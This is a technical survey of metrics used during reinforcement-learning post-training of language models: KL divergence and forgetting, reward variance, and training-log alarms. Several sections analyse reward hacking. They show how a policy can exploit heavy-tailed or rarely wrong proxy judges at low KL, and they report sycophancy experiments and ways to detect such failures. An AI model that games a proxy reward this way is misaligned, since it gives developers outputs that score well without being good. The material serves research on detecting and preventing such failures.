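They treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. The danger arises when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Take a model that answers as before almost all the time but, with probability 10/*t*, gives an answer whose proxy reward is above *t*. Those rare answers contribute at least 10 to the average reward. The KL depends on how rare they were under the starting model:

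| *t* | Share of answers above *t* after training | KL if that share was 1/*t*³ before | KL if it was e^(−*t*) before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail in the third column, the model can hack more rarely and more extremely, and the KL shrinks towards zero. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so average quality hardly changes if true quality is not itself heavy-tailed. With the exponential tail, the KL stays near 10.

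The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty. They think the danger is greater when software holds KL at a fixed target, because training may then make the model's hacks more extreme at the expense of quality. A bounded reward, such as a check of whether an answer is right, rules out this failure.

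Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence requires more than errors that average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, the errors meet that weaker condition, but answers within one standard deviation of average quality get noisy scores and all other answers get exact ones. The highest scores go mostly to middling answers that were lucky, so harder selection never yields answers much better than middling.

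Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which mostly appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate, but the text they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would produce a KL of about 13 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiment, unless the reward models in that experiment were different. Kwa and colleagues suspect that those models' errors depended on the quality of the answers.

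A model can fail at a modest KL even when rewards aren't extreme. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that is right about typical answers and wrong about a few rare ones. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and the judge scores bad answers 1 point above good ones when an expert would score them 1 point below. If experts check 200 of the starting model's answers, there is an 82% chance that none of them will be bad, in which case the judge will look perfect.

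Suppose the starting model gives bad answers one time in 1,000, and each earns a reward 1 point higher than a good answer. The best possible policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward / penalty coefficient) and rescales. With a coefficient of 0.1, bad answers become about 22,000 times as likely relative to good ones and make up 96% of the output. The KL is then 6.4. Even if every answer were bad, it would be only log 1,000 = 6.9, provided the bad answers kept their relative frequencies. An alarm set at 10 would never go off, because the starting model already gave bad answers often enough to keep the KL below that.

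Dandapanthula and colleagues suggest having experts label answers from a model already optimised against the judge, where overrated answers are common, with extra weight on that model's less likely answers. They then use these labels to correct the judge before the final training run. This reduced reward hacking in experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge using the starting model's answers.

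## When does KL show how much a model has forgotten?

A reward that is always right prevents overoptimisation, but the model can still forget skills. Finding out which skills it has lost requires a separate benchmark for each, and no team can test every skill of a general-purpose model. Measuring KL on the training prompts would be a much easier way to gauge forgetting.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that this KL predicts forgetting. According to their "empirical forgetting law", the further a model's answers on the new task move from the starting model's, the more of its old skills it loses, whichever method trained it. Other researchers have since relied on the law. *GFT* (2026) proposes a new training method and uses average KL on the training data as a proxy for forgetting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, assume the law to predict that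 one method will forget more than another.

### The evidence for the law

Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry or tool use with each method, using many hyperparameter settings and no KL penalty. They then tested its old skills on six benchmarks, in areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming. At the same accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more of their old skills. A quadratic curve relating forgetting to KL had an R-squared of 0.71 across both methods.

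Language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so the researchers also built a small image task. A three-layer network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. It then trained on the digits alone, while the researchers measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so many solutions are equally accurate. One supervised version learned to answer 0 for even digits and 1 for odd ones, and another learned to answer 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones. A single curve relating forgetting to KL fit both these versions and the reinforcement learning runs, with an R-squared of 0.96. The experiment produced about 500 models per method, though some were checkpoints of the same run.

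On this task, Shenfeld and colleagues also tried other measures of how much the network had changed:

| Measure of change | R-squared with forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Weights, measured in three ways | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Internal activations, measured in two ways | 0.52 and 0.55 |

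They rejected another candidate, the share of weights that change at all. Reinforcement learning had seemed to change few weights only because of rounding in bf16, and the effect disappeared when they trained in 32 bits.

Reverse KL, which training software usually logs, predicted forgetting almost as well as forward KL. But the network tested had only ten possible answers, so both could be computed exactly. In a language model, the two could differ much more, and KL estimates are also noisy.

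### The oracle test

A good fit between KL and forgetting doesn't show that moving away from the starting model causes forgetting. A higher learning rate, for example, could raise both without either affecting the other. So Shenfeld and colleagues designed training labels to keep KL as low as possible. For each image, they calculated the label distribution closest to the starting network's output among those that are always correct, and called it the oracle distribution.

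Suppose the network sees an even digit and gives a probability of 0.2 to "0", 0.3 to "4", 0.1 to "6" and 0.4 to the odd digits together. The oracle distribution drops the odd digits and keeps the proportions among the rest, which become 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. A network that matched it would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.6) = 0.51. A network that always answered "0" would be just as accurate, but its reverse KL would be log(1/0.2) = 1.61. (Forward KL is infinite in both cases, because both networks have ruled out answers that the starting network sometimes gave.)

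Supervised training on the oracle labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence than the fit because it separates KL from the training method. In the other runs, supervised training came with both high KL and heavy forgetting, so those runs couldn't rule out that it damages old skills in some way unrelated to KL. If it did, the oracle runs would have suffered the same damage, but changing the labels alone reversed the ranking of the two methods. The test also resembles the decision a training team faces, because it used the law to predict the effect of a new recipe.

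The test doesn't single out forward KL. Labels that keep the network's preferences intact also keep reverse KL and total variation small, so any of the three might be what matters. The test also used a tiny network. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a large shift on the new task disrupts old skills, or whether the law holds for the largest models.

### A weaker relation in language models

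A language model has its own version of the oracle labels. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that sampling a model's answers and discarding the wrong ones gives the always-correct distribution with the lowest reverse KL from that model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models on exactly this kind of data, although they weren't testing the oracle result. They compared it with supervised training on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and with GRPO. For two small models and three new tasks, they report forward KL and the average number of percentage points lost on other tasks:

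| Model and new task | Own correct answers: KL, points lost | Larger model's answers: KL, points lost | GRPO: KL, points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1,254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
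| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

Models trained on their own answers forgot far more than models trained with GRPO, the opposite of the oracle result. This is still consistent with the law, because their KL was also far higher. Two passes over a few fixed answers per prompt probably moved the models far from the distribution those answers came from. When Chen and colleagues collected fresh answers from the current model before each pass, supervised training caused little or no forgetting. Training on answers saved from a GRPO run also caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. So training on low-KL data doesn't guarantee that the model's KL stays low, and a language-model version of the oracle test would have to check that it did.

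Over the 18 pairs in the table, the correlation between KL and forgetting is 0.52. GRPO had lower KL and forgot less in all 12 comparisons with a supervised recipe. Between the two supervised recipes, the one with the higher KL forgot more in only two of six cases, although one of the four exceptions was close to a tie.

The table also shows why a team can't reuse a KL limit from another task. Qwen lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing at 70.6. The Countdown values are so large that they are presumably totals per answer, not averages per token.

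For teams that only use reinforcement learning, the GRPO column matters most. KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6 there, but models never lost more than 1.6 points, so there was hardly any forgetting for KL to predict.

### How a good fit can still rank recipes badly

R-squared depends on how much the runs in the pool differ. Suppose forgetting has a standard deviation of 10 points across a set of runs, and KL accounts for 71% of the variance. The leftover scatter has a standard deviation of 10 × √0.29 = 5.4 points for one run, and 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 for the difference between two. If the scatter is normal and independent between runs, these are the chances that the run with the lower KL really forgot less:

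| Difference in forgetting predicted from KL | R-squared 0.71 | R-squared 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 99.6% | about 100% |
| 5 points | 74% | 96% |
| 2 points | 60% | 76% |
| 1 point | 55% | 64% |

KL can therefore distinguish supervised training from reinforcement learning almost every time, yet do little better than chance at distinguishing two similar recipes. Running more seeds would reduce the random scatter, but not the scatter that arises because some recipes cause more or less forgetting than expected from their KL.

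Cruder measures can also work for the easy comparison. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a method that tries random changes to all the weights and favours those that raise the reward. The random method changed the weights about a thousand times as much and caused much more forgetting. Weight change would have ranked these two methods correctly, although it did poorly in the image task.

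Weight change can be a very poor guide to forgetting among similar runs. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, reports that among runs with nearly the same accuracy on one new dataset, choosing by weight change led to a run with 23.0% retention when 86.2% was attainable.

In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) report the most direct test of KL on similar recipes. They taught models new facts from news-style or biomedical documents, without reinforcement learning, and measured losses in maths and instruction following. Across the eight combinations of two models, two sets of documents and two skills, the correlation between KL and forgetting ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, and three of the correlations were negative. Each was calculated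 from only six recipes, so its magnitude would have to exceed about 0.81 to be clearly different from zero. The study is too small to overturn the law, but it gives no support for using KL to choose among such recipes.

### KL on old tasks and on new ones

The law is surprising because it uses prompts from the new task. There is a simpler reason to expect KL on the old task to matter. If a model's answers to old prompts barely change, its score on them can't change much either. *TMS* (2026) and *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) both prove results of this kind from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that

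change in average score ≤ √(KL / 2)

for scores between 0 and 1 and KL per whole answer. With a KL of 0.02 on old prompts, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. With a KL of 2, the limit is 100 points, so it rules nothing out. A 200-token answer reaches that at only 0.01 per token. No such limit applies to KL on the new task.

Experiments mildly favour measuring KL on the earlier task's prompts rather than the new task's. In *CRAFT* (2026), pairs of tasks shared one small trainable addition to a frozen model, so learning the second task could damage performance on the first. On one model, a distance based on KL had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the damage when measured on the earlier task's prompts, and −0.24 when measured on the new task's. On another model, neither version predicted the damage.

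Generic text isn't a safe substitute for old prompts when measuring forgetting. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) measured changes in models' internal representations instead of KL. A method that stores new material in a separate memory changed representations of generic text by only 6.1%, compared with 30.3% for a method that merges its updates into the model, but the memory method hurt performance on earlier tasks more. Representation changes on inputs from those tasks tracked the damage much better.

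The clearest contrary result also concerns KL on old tasks. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning model kept more of its old skills, even though its KL was larger. It also kept more of the original model's circuit, the set of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that produced its answers. After two passes over the data, it still used 72.5% of those heads, compared with 59.0% for the supervised model.

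This doesn't test the forgetting law directly, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on the old tasks. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so they compared one stage of training with two, rather than two methods from the same starting point. They used a single model and don't report how large the difference in KL was. The result is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which sets an upper limit on how much a model can forget at a given KL but no lower limit. For example, a model can reword all its answers and still get them right. The circuit may not explain the retained skills, since the researchers identified it on chemistry questions.

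A single KL value also can't show which skill has suffered. Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths by having it imitate a copy of itself that had seen extra information, such as the solution. The trained model's score on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5%, while its score on a tool-calling benchmark rose from 76.3% to 77.7%. They found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to maths, while scores on very different tasks mostly improved.

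How much safety a model loses at a given KL also depends on the starting model. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Mistral under 48 settings. One version had been trained with ordinary GRPO and the other with a variant designed to make safe behaviour survive later training. The second stayed safer across the same range of KL, so a KL limit that protects one starting model may not protect another. In both versions, helpfulness collapsed once KL passed about 0.3 per token. That threshold could be a useful warning of severe damage in this model, but most settings stayed below it, and the differences in safety appeared there.

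### Does a KL penalty prevent forgetting?

If KL accounted for all forgetting, lowering it with a penalty should preserve old skills. Chen and colleagues found that removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Models trained with GRPO forgot little even without the penalty, so there was little for it to improve.

A KL penalty has more room to reduce forgetting in supervised training, but the results are mixed. When Padmanabhan and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from news-style documents, the model's maths score fell from 37.2% to 23.9% without the penalty and to 36.2% with it, although the penalty also reduced how much the model learned. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instruction following fell from 85.3% to 68.1% without the penalty and to 64.9% with it.

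*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tried three strengths of reverse-KL penalty on Qwen3-8B. Weak penalties left forgetting almost unchanged, and stronger ones could reduce learning without restoring old skills. These penalties act on the supplied training answers, so they may do little to stop the model from changing on other prompts. A team that adds such a penalty still has to test the skills it wants to keep.

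## When does reward variance show that a model can still learn?

Unlike entropy and KL, which depend only on the probabilities that models give to text, reward variance also depends on the scorer. Teams use it to judge whether the model has anything to learn from in the next update.

A prompt on which every answer earns the same reward gives GRPO no learning signal. With right-or-wrong rewards and a success rate of *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and a group of eight answers agrees entirely with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸:

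| Success rate | Reward variance | Chance that 8 answers agree | Chance that 64 answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% | almost zero |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% | 4% |

Success rates of 0.1 and 0.05 give the same numbers as 0.9 and 0.95.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines a metric for this, the share of prompts whose answers differ in reward. The share depends heavily on group size, the number of answers sampled per prompt. If a model has a 95% chance of solving each prompt on each attempt, the expected share is 34% with groups of eight and 96% with groups of 64, so teams with different group sizes can't use the same threshold.

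Since GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it might seem that any variance above zero is as good as any other. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this is wrong. If *k* of *G* answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*) and each wrong one has −√(*k*/(*G* − *k*)). Averaged over the group, the update is

(√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*) × (average gradient of right answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

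where an answer's gradient is the change in weights that makes it more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 when four of eight answers are right and 0.33 when one is. Without GRPO's division, the factor would be the variance, which is 0.25 and 0.11. The division therefore narrows the difference between the two prompts but doesn't remove it.

### Why low variance slows learning

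The problem also arises when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* that the size of the expected gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards to the power 2/3. This holds whether the average reward is high or low.

The reason is how a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose one answer earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the model gives the good answer a probability of *p*. Raising that answer's logit increases the average reward at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*). The rate is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.001 when *p* is 0.001, although the average reward has much more room to rise in the second case. Supervised training on the good answer doesn't have this problem, because raising the logit increases the answer's log probability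 at a rate of 1 − *p*, which is largest when the good answer is least likely.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text datasets, three of which had many prompts with both low reward variance and low reward. On one of these three, NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training. To test whether such prompts improve slowly only because the model rarely samples a good answer, the researchers used small classification tasks where they could calculate the exact gradient without sampling. Reinforcement learning still made little progress on low-variance examples, while supervised training learned them quickly.

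Reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, and making the outputs more random with higher temperatures or entropy bonuses didn't improve it. Adding a supervised stage beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. So a team can't assume that raising entropy will also give the model more to learn from.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extended the result from a single gradient to a whole run. For the average reward to rise by a given amount, training needs at least a time proportional to

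(average reward variance under the starting model)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The theorem holds for both the gold reward and the proxy reward that training optimises, because neither can change much until the model's weights do.

The proof shows that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives small, as well as the initial gradient. Small higher derivatives keep the gradient from growing rapidly once training begins, so the weights move slowly. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps. It gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

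### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a model is equally likely to write answers A, B and C, where C is best and A is worst. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 is perfectly accurate, but the reward variance is only 0.00007. Another that scores them 0, 1 and 0.9 wrongly ranks B above C, but the variance is 0.20. Training on the second set of scores will move the model away from A much faster, even though it will eventually make B more likely than C.

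Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using another reward model's scores as the gold reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of data. These ranked 59–66% of the language model's own answers correctly and had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The researchers made a sixth proxy by shrinking the gold reward's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but left a variance of 0.11. The gold reward rose significantly more slowly with this perfectly accurate proxy than with the less accurate ones. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

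They repeated the experiment in three other settings and calculated how well variance under the starting model predicted the gains after half a pass over the prompts:

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance plus accuracy, and gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
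| Pythia-1B, other supervised data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Reward variance predicted the proxy gain much better than the gold gain, and adding accuracy improved the prediction of the gold gain every time. Each correlation comes from only six reward models, so the weaker correlations could be due to chance. One of the six models was built to have low variance, and it may account for much of the relation between variance and gain.

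That model's disadvantage would also mostly disappear under GRPO. Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would undo the thousandfold shrinking almost exactly. Dividing can't help when variance is low because good answers are rare, since most groups then contain none. It also magnifies tiny differences between scores, even when they are only noise.

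The best reward model also depends on the language model. If a reward model gives a high score only to a kind of answer that the language model never writes, all the answers it does write will get similar scores. Razin and colleagues trained six language models with each of four public reward models. These are the gold gains for three of the six:

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
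|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

RM-Gemma-2B produced the highest reward variance and the largest proxy gain with all six language models. Yet it produced the smallest gold gain with four of them and the largest with none, although some differences are within the noise. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gold gain. Variance predicts how fast the proxy reward will rise, not whether the proxy is right, so a team that chose its reward model by variance alone would have chosen badly.

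### One value, several causes

Low variance can mean that the model has mastered its prompts or that it has collapsed, and high variance can come from an erratic scorer. Each ambiguity calls for a different second measurement:

| What the log shows | Possible causes | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Variance near zero | The model solves every prompt, or fails every prompt | Mean reward |
| Variance near zero and mean reward high | The model has mastered the task, or always gives a kind of answer that the scorer overrates | Gold reward |
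| Every answer in a group is wrong | The model can't solve the prompt, or solves it occasionally | More attempts at the prompt |
| High variance | The answers differ in quality, or the scores are noisy | A second, independent score for the same answers |

Sampling more attempts can reveal successes that a small sample misses. A model with a 5% success rate has a 34% chance of at least one success in eight attempts and a 96% chance in 64.

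Grading every answer twice exposes random grading errors. Suppose every answer to a prompt is wrong, but the grader marks a random 10% of them right each time. The reward variance is 0.09, the same as with a perfect grader and a model that succeeds 10% of the time. GRPO would then reinforce wrong answers that happened to be marked right. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the real variance, which is zero with the random grader and 0.09 with the perfect one. This check misses errors that the grader repeats, such as a preference for long answers. Finding those requires comparing the grader's scores with the gold reward.

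Noise can also come from the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained models on FrozenLake, a game in which the player may slip in a random direction. Training only on high-variance prompts clearly helped when the randomness was 50% or less, but the advantage disappeared at 80–100%, where much of the difference in reward between two attempts was luck.

Low variance may even harm training, because a KL penalty or an entropy bonus still acts on prompts whose rewards are all equal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) isolated this effect by training on 190 maths problems for which 512 sampled answers had been either all correct or all incorrect. The KL penalty dominated the updates, so they mainly kept the model near its starting point.

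Wang and colleagues argue that such updates can cause what they call template collapse, in which a model's reasoning no longer depends on the prompt. Entropy can miss this because the reasoning still varies from one attempt to the next. To detect the collapse, they calculate the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch and check whether the prompt it came from gives the highest one. With 64 prompts, completely generic reasoning would pass this check only 1.6% of the time. Across runs with different settings, the best measure of this kind had a modest rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for measures of entropy.

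### Filtering out prompts without variance

If prompts without reward variance don't help the model learn, a team can drop them. DAPO's filter does this, but only after the model has generated a group of answers to each prompt and they have all earned the same reward. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore predicts each prompt's difficulty and skips the very easy or very hard ones before generating any answers.

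Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, show how much the cost of discarded answers matters. Between 30% and 99% of the prompts in their batches had no variance, and generating answers took about half of each training step. They compared GRPO with and without DAPO's filter on two Qwen3 models. These are average accuracies over six maths benchmarks:

| Method | 1.7B model | 8B model |
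|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| GRPO with filter, same number of answers | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| GRPO with filter, same number of updates | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

With the same number of generated answers, the larger model scored almost 15 points lower with filtering than with plain GRPO, because filtering discarded so many answers that the model received far fewer updates. Matching the number of updates took roughly three to five times as many answers, and the filter then helped the smaller model slightly and the larger one not at all. *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) also found no benefit for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.6% with the filter and 71.2% without it.

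Other results are more favourable. Wang and colleagues keep only the prompts with the highest reward variance. Averaged over four tasks, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's peak success rate by 6.9 points with PPO and 3.7 with GRPO, but by only 0.8 with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. On FrozenLake, filtering lowered the GRPO result by 3 points. It lowered the result by 5 points in another FrozenLake run, where variance was similar for all prompts and the filter therefore discarded them almost at random. They suggest checking how much variance differs between prompts before filtering. This advice is sensible, but they support it with only three settings.

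When rewards are continuous, answers to the same prompt rarely get exactly the same reward. *RLPR* (2025) therefore drops prompts whose reward standard deviation falls below a threshold that moves with the recent average. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) tested this filter on two tasks without simple right answers. The win rate over the starting model rose from 57.8% to 58.6% on one task and from 54.2% to 55.2% on the other. A version that measured variance only on the tokens most sensitive to the model's reasoning reached 59.8% and 55.7%. These gains are small, and a noisy score could easily let a prompt pass either filter.

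### Reusing them instead

Le and colleagues' own method, RL-ZVP, in the last row of their table, uses prompts without reward variance for training. It rewards every answer in an all-correct group and penalises every answer in an all-wrong one. Tokens the model was uncertain about get larger rewards and smaller penalties. RL-ZVP beat GRPO by 2.8 points on the smaller model and 5.2 on the larger, so a model can learn from a group that has no variance. GRPO ignores these groups because it only compares answers with each other, even though the scorer has marked each one right or wrong.

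*Beyond Entropy* (2026) criticises weighting tokens by entropy, since high entropy at a token can reflect confusion in the model. The paper's alternative tries to tell helpful tokens from harmful ones. In a comparison that trained only on groups without reward variance, it beat RL-ZVP by 3.2 points on average.

Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*, change the prompt instead. When a model fails more than half its attempts at a question, they have it try again with a correct answer from a larger model and one of its own wrong answers in the prompt, without saying which is which. In a second kind of prompt, they list the model's wrong answers and ask it to avoid them. Compared with GRPO that also repeated hard questions, their method raised the average score on ten text benchmarks from 28.7% to 33.1% for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and from 47.4% to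 50.4% for one with 2 billion. The larger model's answers contain new information, so restored reward variance may not explain the whole gain.

Raising the temperature can also restore differences between answers. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises it only for prompts that no longer give a signal, and reports better average accuracy on maths benchmarks. Higher temperatures failed on NarrativeQA, perhaps because good answers there were too rare to sample even with more randomness.

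### Does more variance mean more learning?

In the most direct test, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance at each step and trained four models, each on one quarter of the prompts. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Training on either of the top two quarters clearly worked better than training on either of the bottom two, but the order within each pair made little difference. Almost all the prompts in the bottom two quarters had variances near zero, so the result is stronger evidence for avoiding those prompts than for seeking the highest possible variance.

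Models learn slowly from some prompts even when the rewards vary. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts through five training runs. Every prompt produced a usable update in at least one run, and 35 of them produced at least as many as the average learnable prompt, yet the model improved slowly on them.

Among prompts with variance, a model may learn more from the harder ones. *ReNCE* (2026) found that keeping only prompts with at least half the answers wrong worked better for its training method than keeping every prompt with some variance. A team applying this rule has to log the success rate, since variance alone can't identify the harder prompts.

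Raising the share of prompts with reward variance may speed up learning without improving the final model. *Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts on which the model's answers recently received different rewards and reuses them, generating new answers each time. This greatly reduced the number of prompts without variance. Accuracy rose faster than in the baseline run at first, but then levelled off, and the baseline caught up.

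## Can training logs warn of reward hacking or collapse in time?

A metric that measures quality poorly can still be a good alarm. Three numbers describe how well an alarm works: the detection rate (the share of failing runs that set it off), the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy runs that set it off), and the lead time (the number of training steps between the alarm and the failure).

Suppose a team does 1,000 training runs and the model hacks the reward in 20 of them. An alarm with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% goes off in 18 of those 20 runs and in 98 of the other 980, so 16% of its alarms are correct. If the model had hacked the reward in 300 of the runs, 79% would have been correct. So once a team has fixed an unreliable training recipe, most alarms can be false even if the alarm was usually right during debugging.

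Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the team does with flagged runs. If it gives each one a held-out test, it tests 116 runs instead of 1,000 and still finds 18 of the 20 bad ones. Stopping every flagged run would end 98 good runs along with the 18 bad ones.

Watching more metrics catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. With five independent alarms, each going off in 10% of healthy runs, 41% of healthy runs would set off at least one.

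### The case for watching the logs

The best case for log alarms comes from a practitioner, Verma (2026), whose *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* describes more than 20 runs, many of them failures, mostly on models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. According to Verma, most failed runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. The signs are falling entropy, a shrinking spread of rewards, a jump in KL from the starting model, a jump in gradient size, and more answers that the software can't parse.

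Reward plausibly moves late because a model that has stopped learning can keep the same average reward. This happened to the first version of Verma's search agent, which answered questions by searching Wikipedia. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the model stopped improving even though nothing crashed. In a larger model learning to fix software bugs, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the model ended up writing outputs of about four tokens.

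Verma could also act on the warning. The next bug-fixing run used Clip-Cov and a small KL penalty, and entropy stopped collapsing, but that didn't make the model good at fixing bugs. A later version didn't learn, yet it stayed stable for 146 steps, so an entropy alarm would not have gone off.

Behavioral metrics may also give warning. In several failed runs of the search agent, the number of search-and-read turns per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests, as a rule of thumb from these runs, treating 1.5 times the usual number as a warning.

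### Healthy runs that cross the line

Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. If entropy fell at a steady rate in both collapses, the search agent crossed 0.10 around step 186, and the alarm would have gone off about ten steps later, with more than 50 steps of the decline left. The bug-fixing model crossed 0.10 around step 25, so the alarm would have gone off around step 35, after entropy had already reached 0.03. These figures are rough because real curves aren't straight, but waiting for ten low readings can use up the whole lead time in a fast collapse.

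More importantly, the evidence doesn't include a count of healthy runs that crossed the same thresholds, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. The lead time of 30 to 100 steps comes from runs that Verma already knew had failed, and someone looking back at five curves after a failure will often find one that changed before the failure.

The entropy experiments described earlier provide part of the missing count of false alarms. An entropy floor of 0.10 would probably have interrupted most of Cui and colleagues' 11 main runs, although accuracy was rising in all of them. It would also have interrupted at least six of the 19 runs in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Those six ended with a lower pass@64, so a team that samples many answers per problem might want them interrupted. For a team that cares about single-attempt accuracy, these interruptions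 would mostly be false alarms.

Verma also nearly stopped a good run. A 30-billion-parameter model learning maths started at about 1.2% accuracy and seemed to be failing, but it reached 29.7% by step 20. Verma cites entropy, which dipped and then recovered, as an early sign that the model was still learning. The book's table of the run doesn't really support this. Accuracy had already risen several-fold by step 10, when entropy was still dipping, so a validation test would have shown the improvement sooner.

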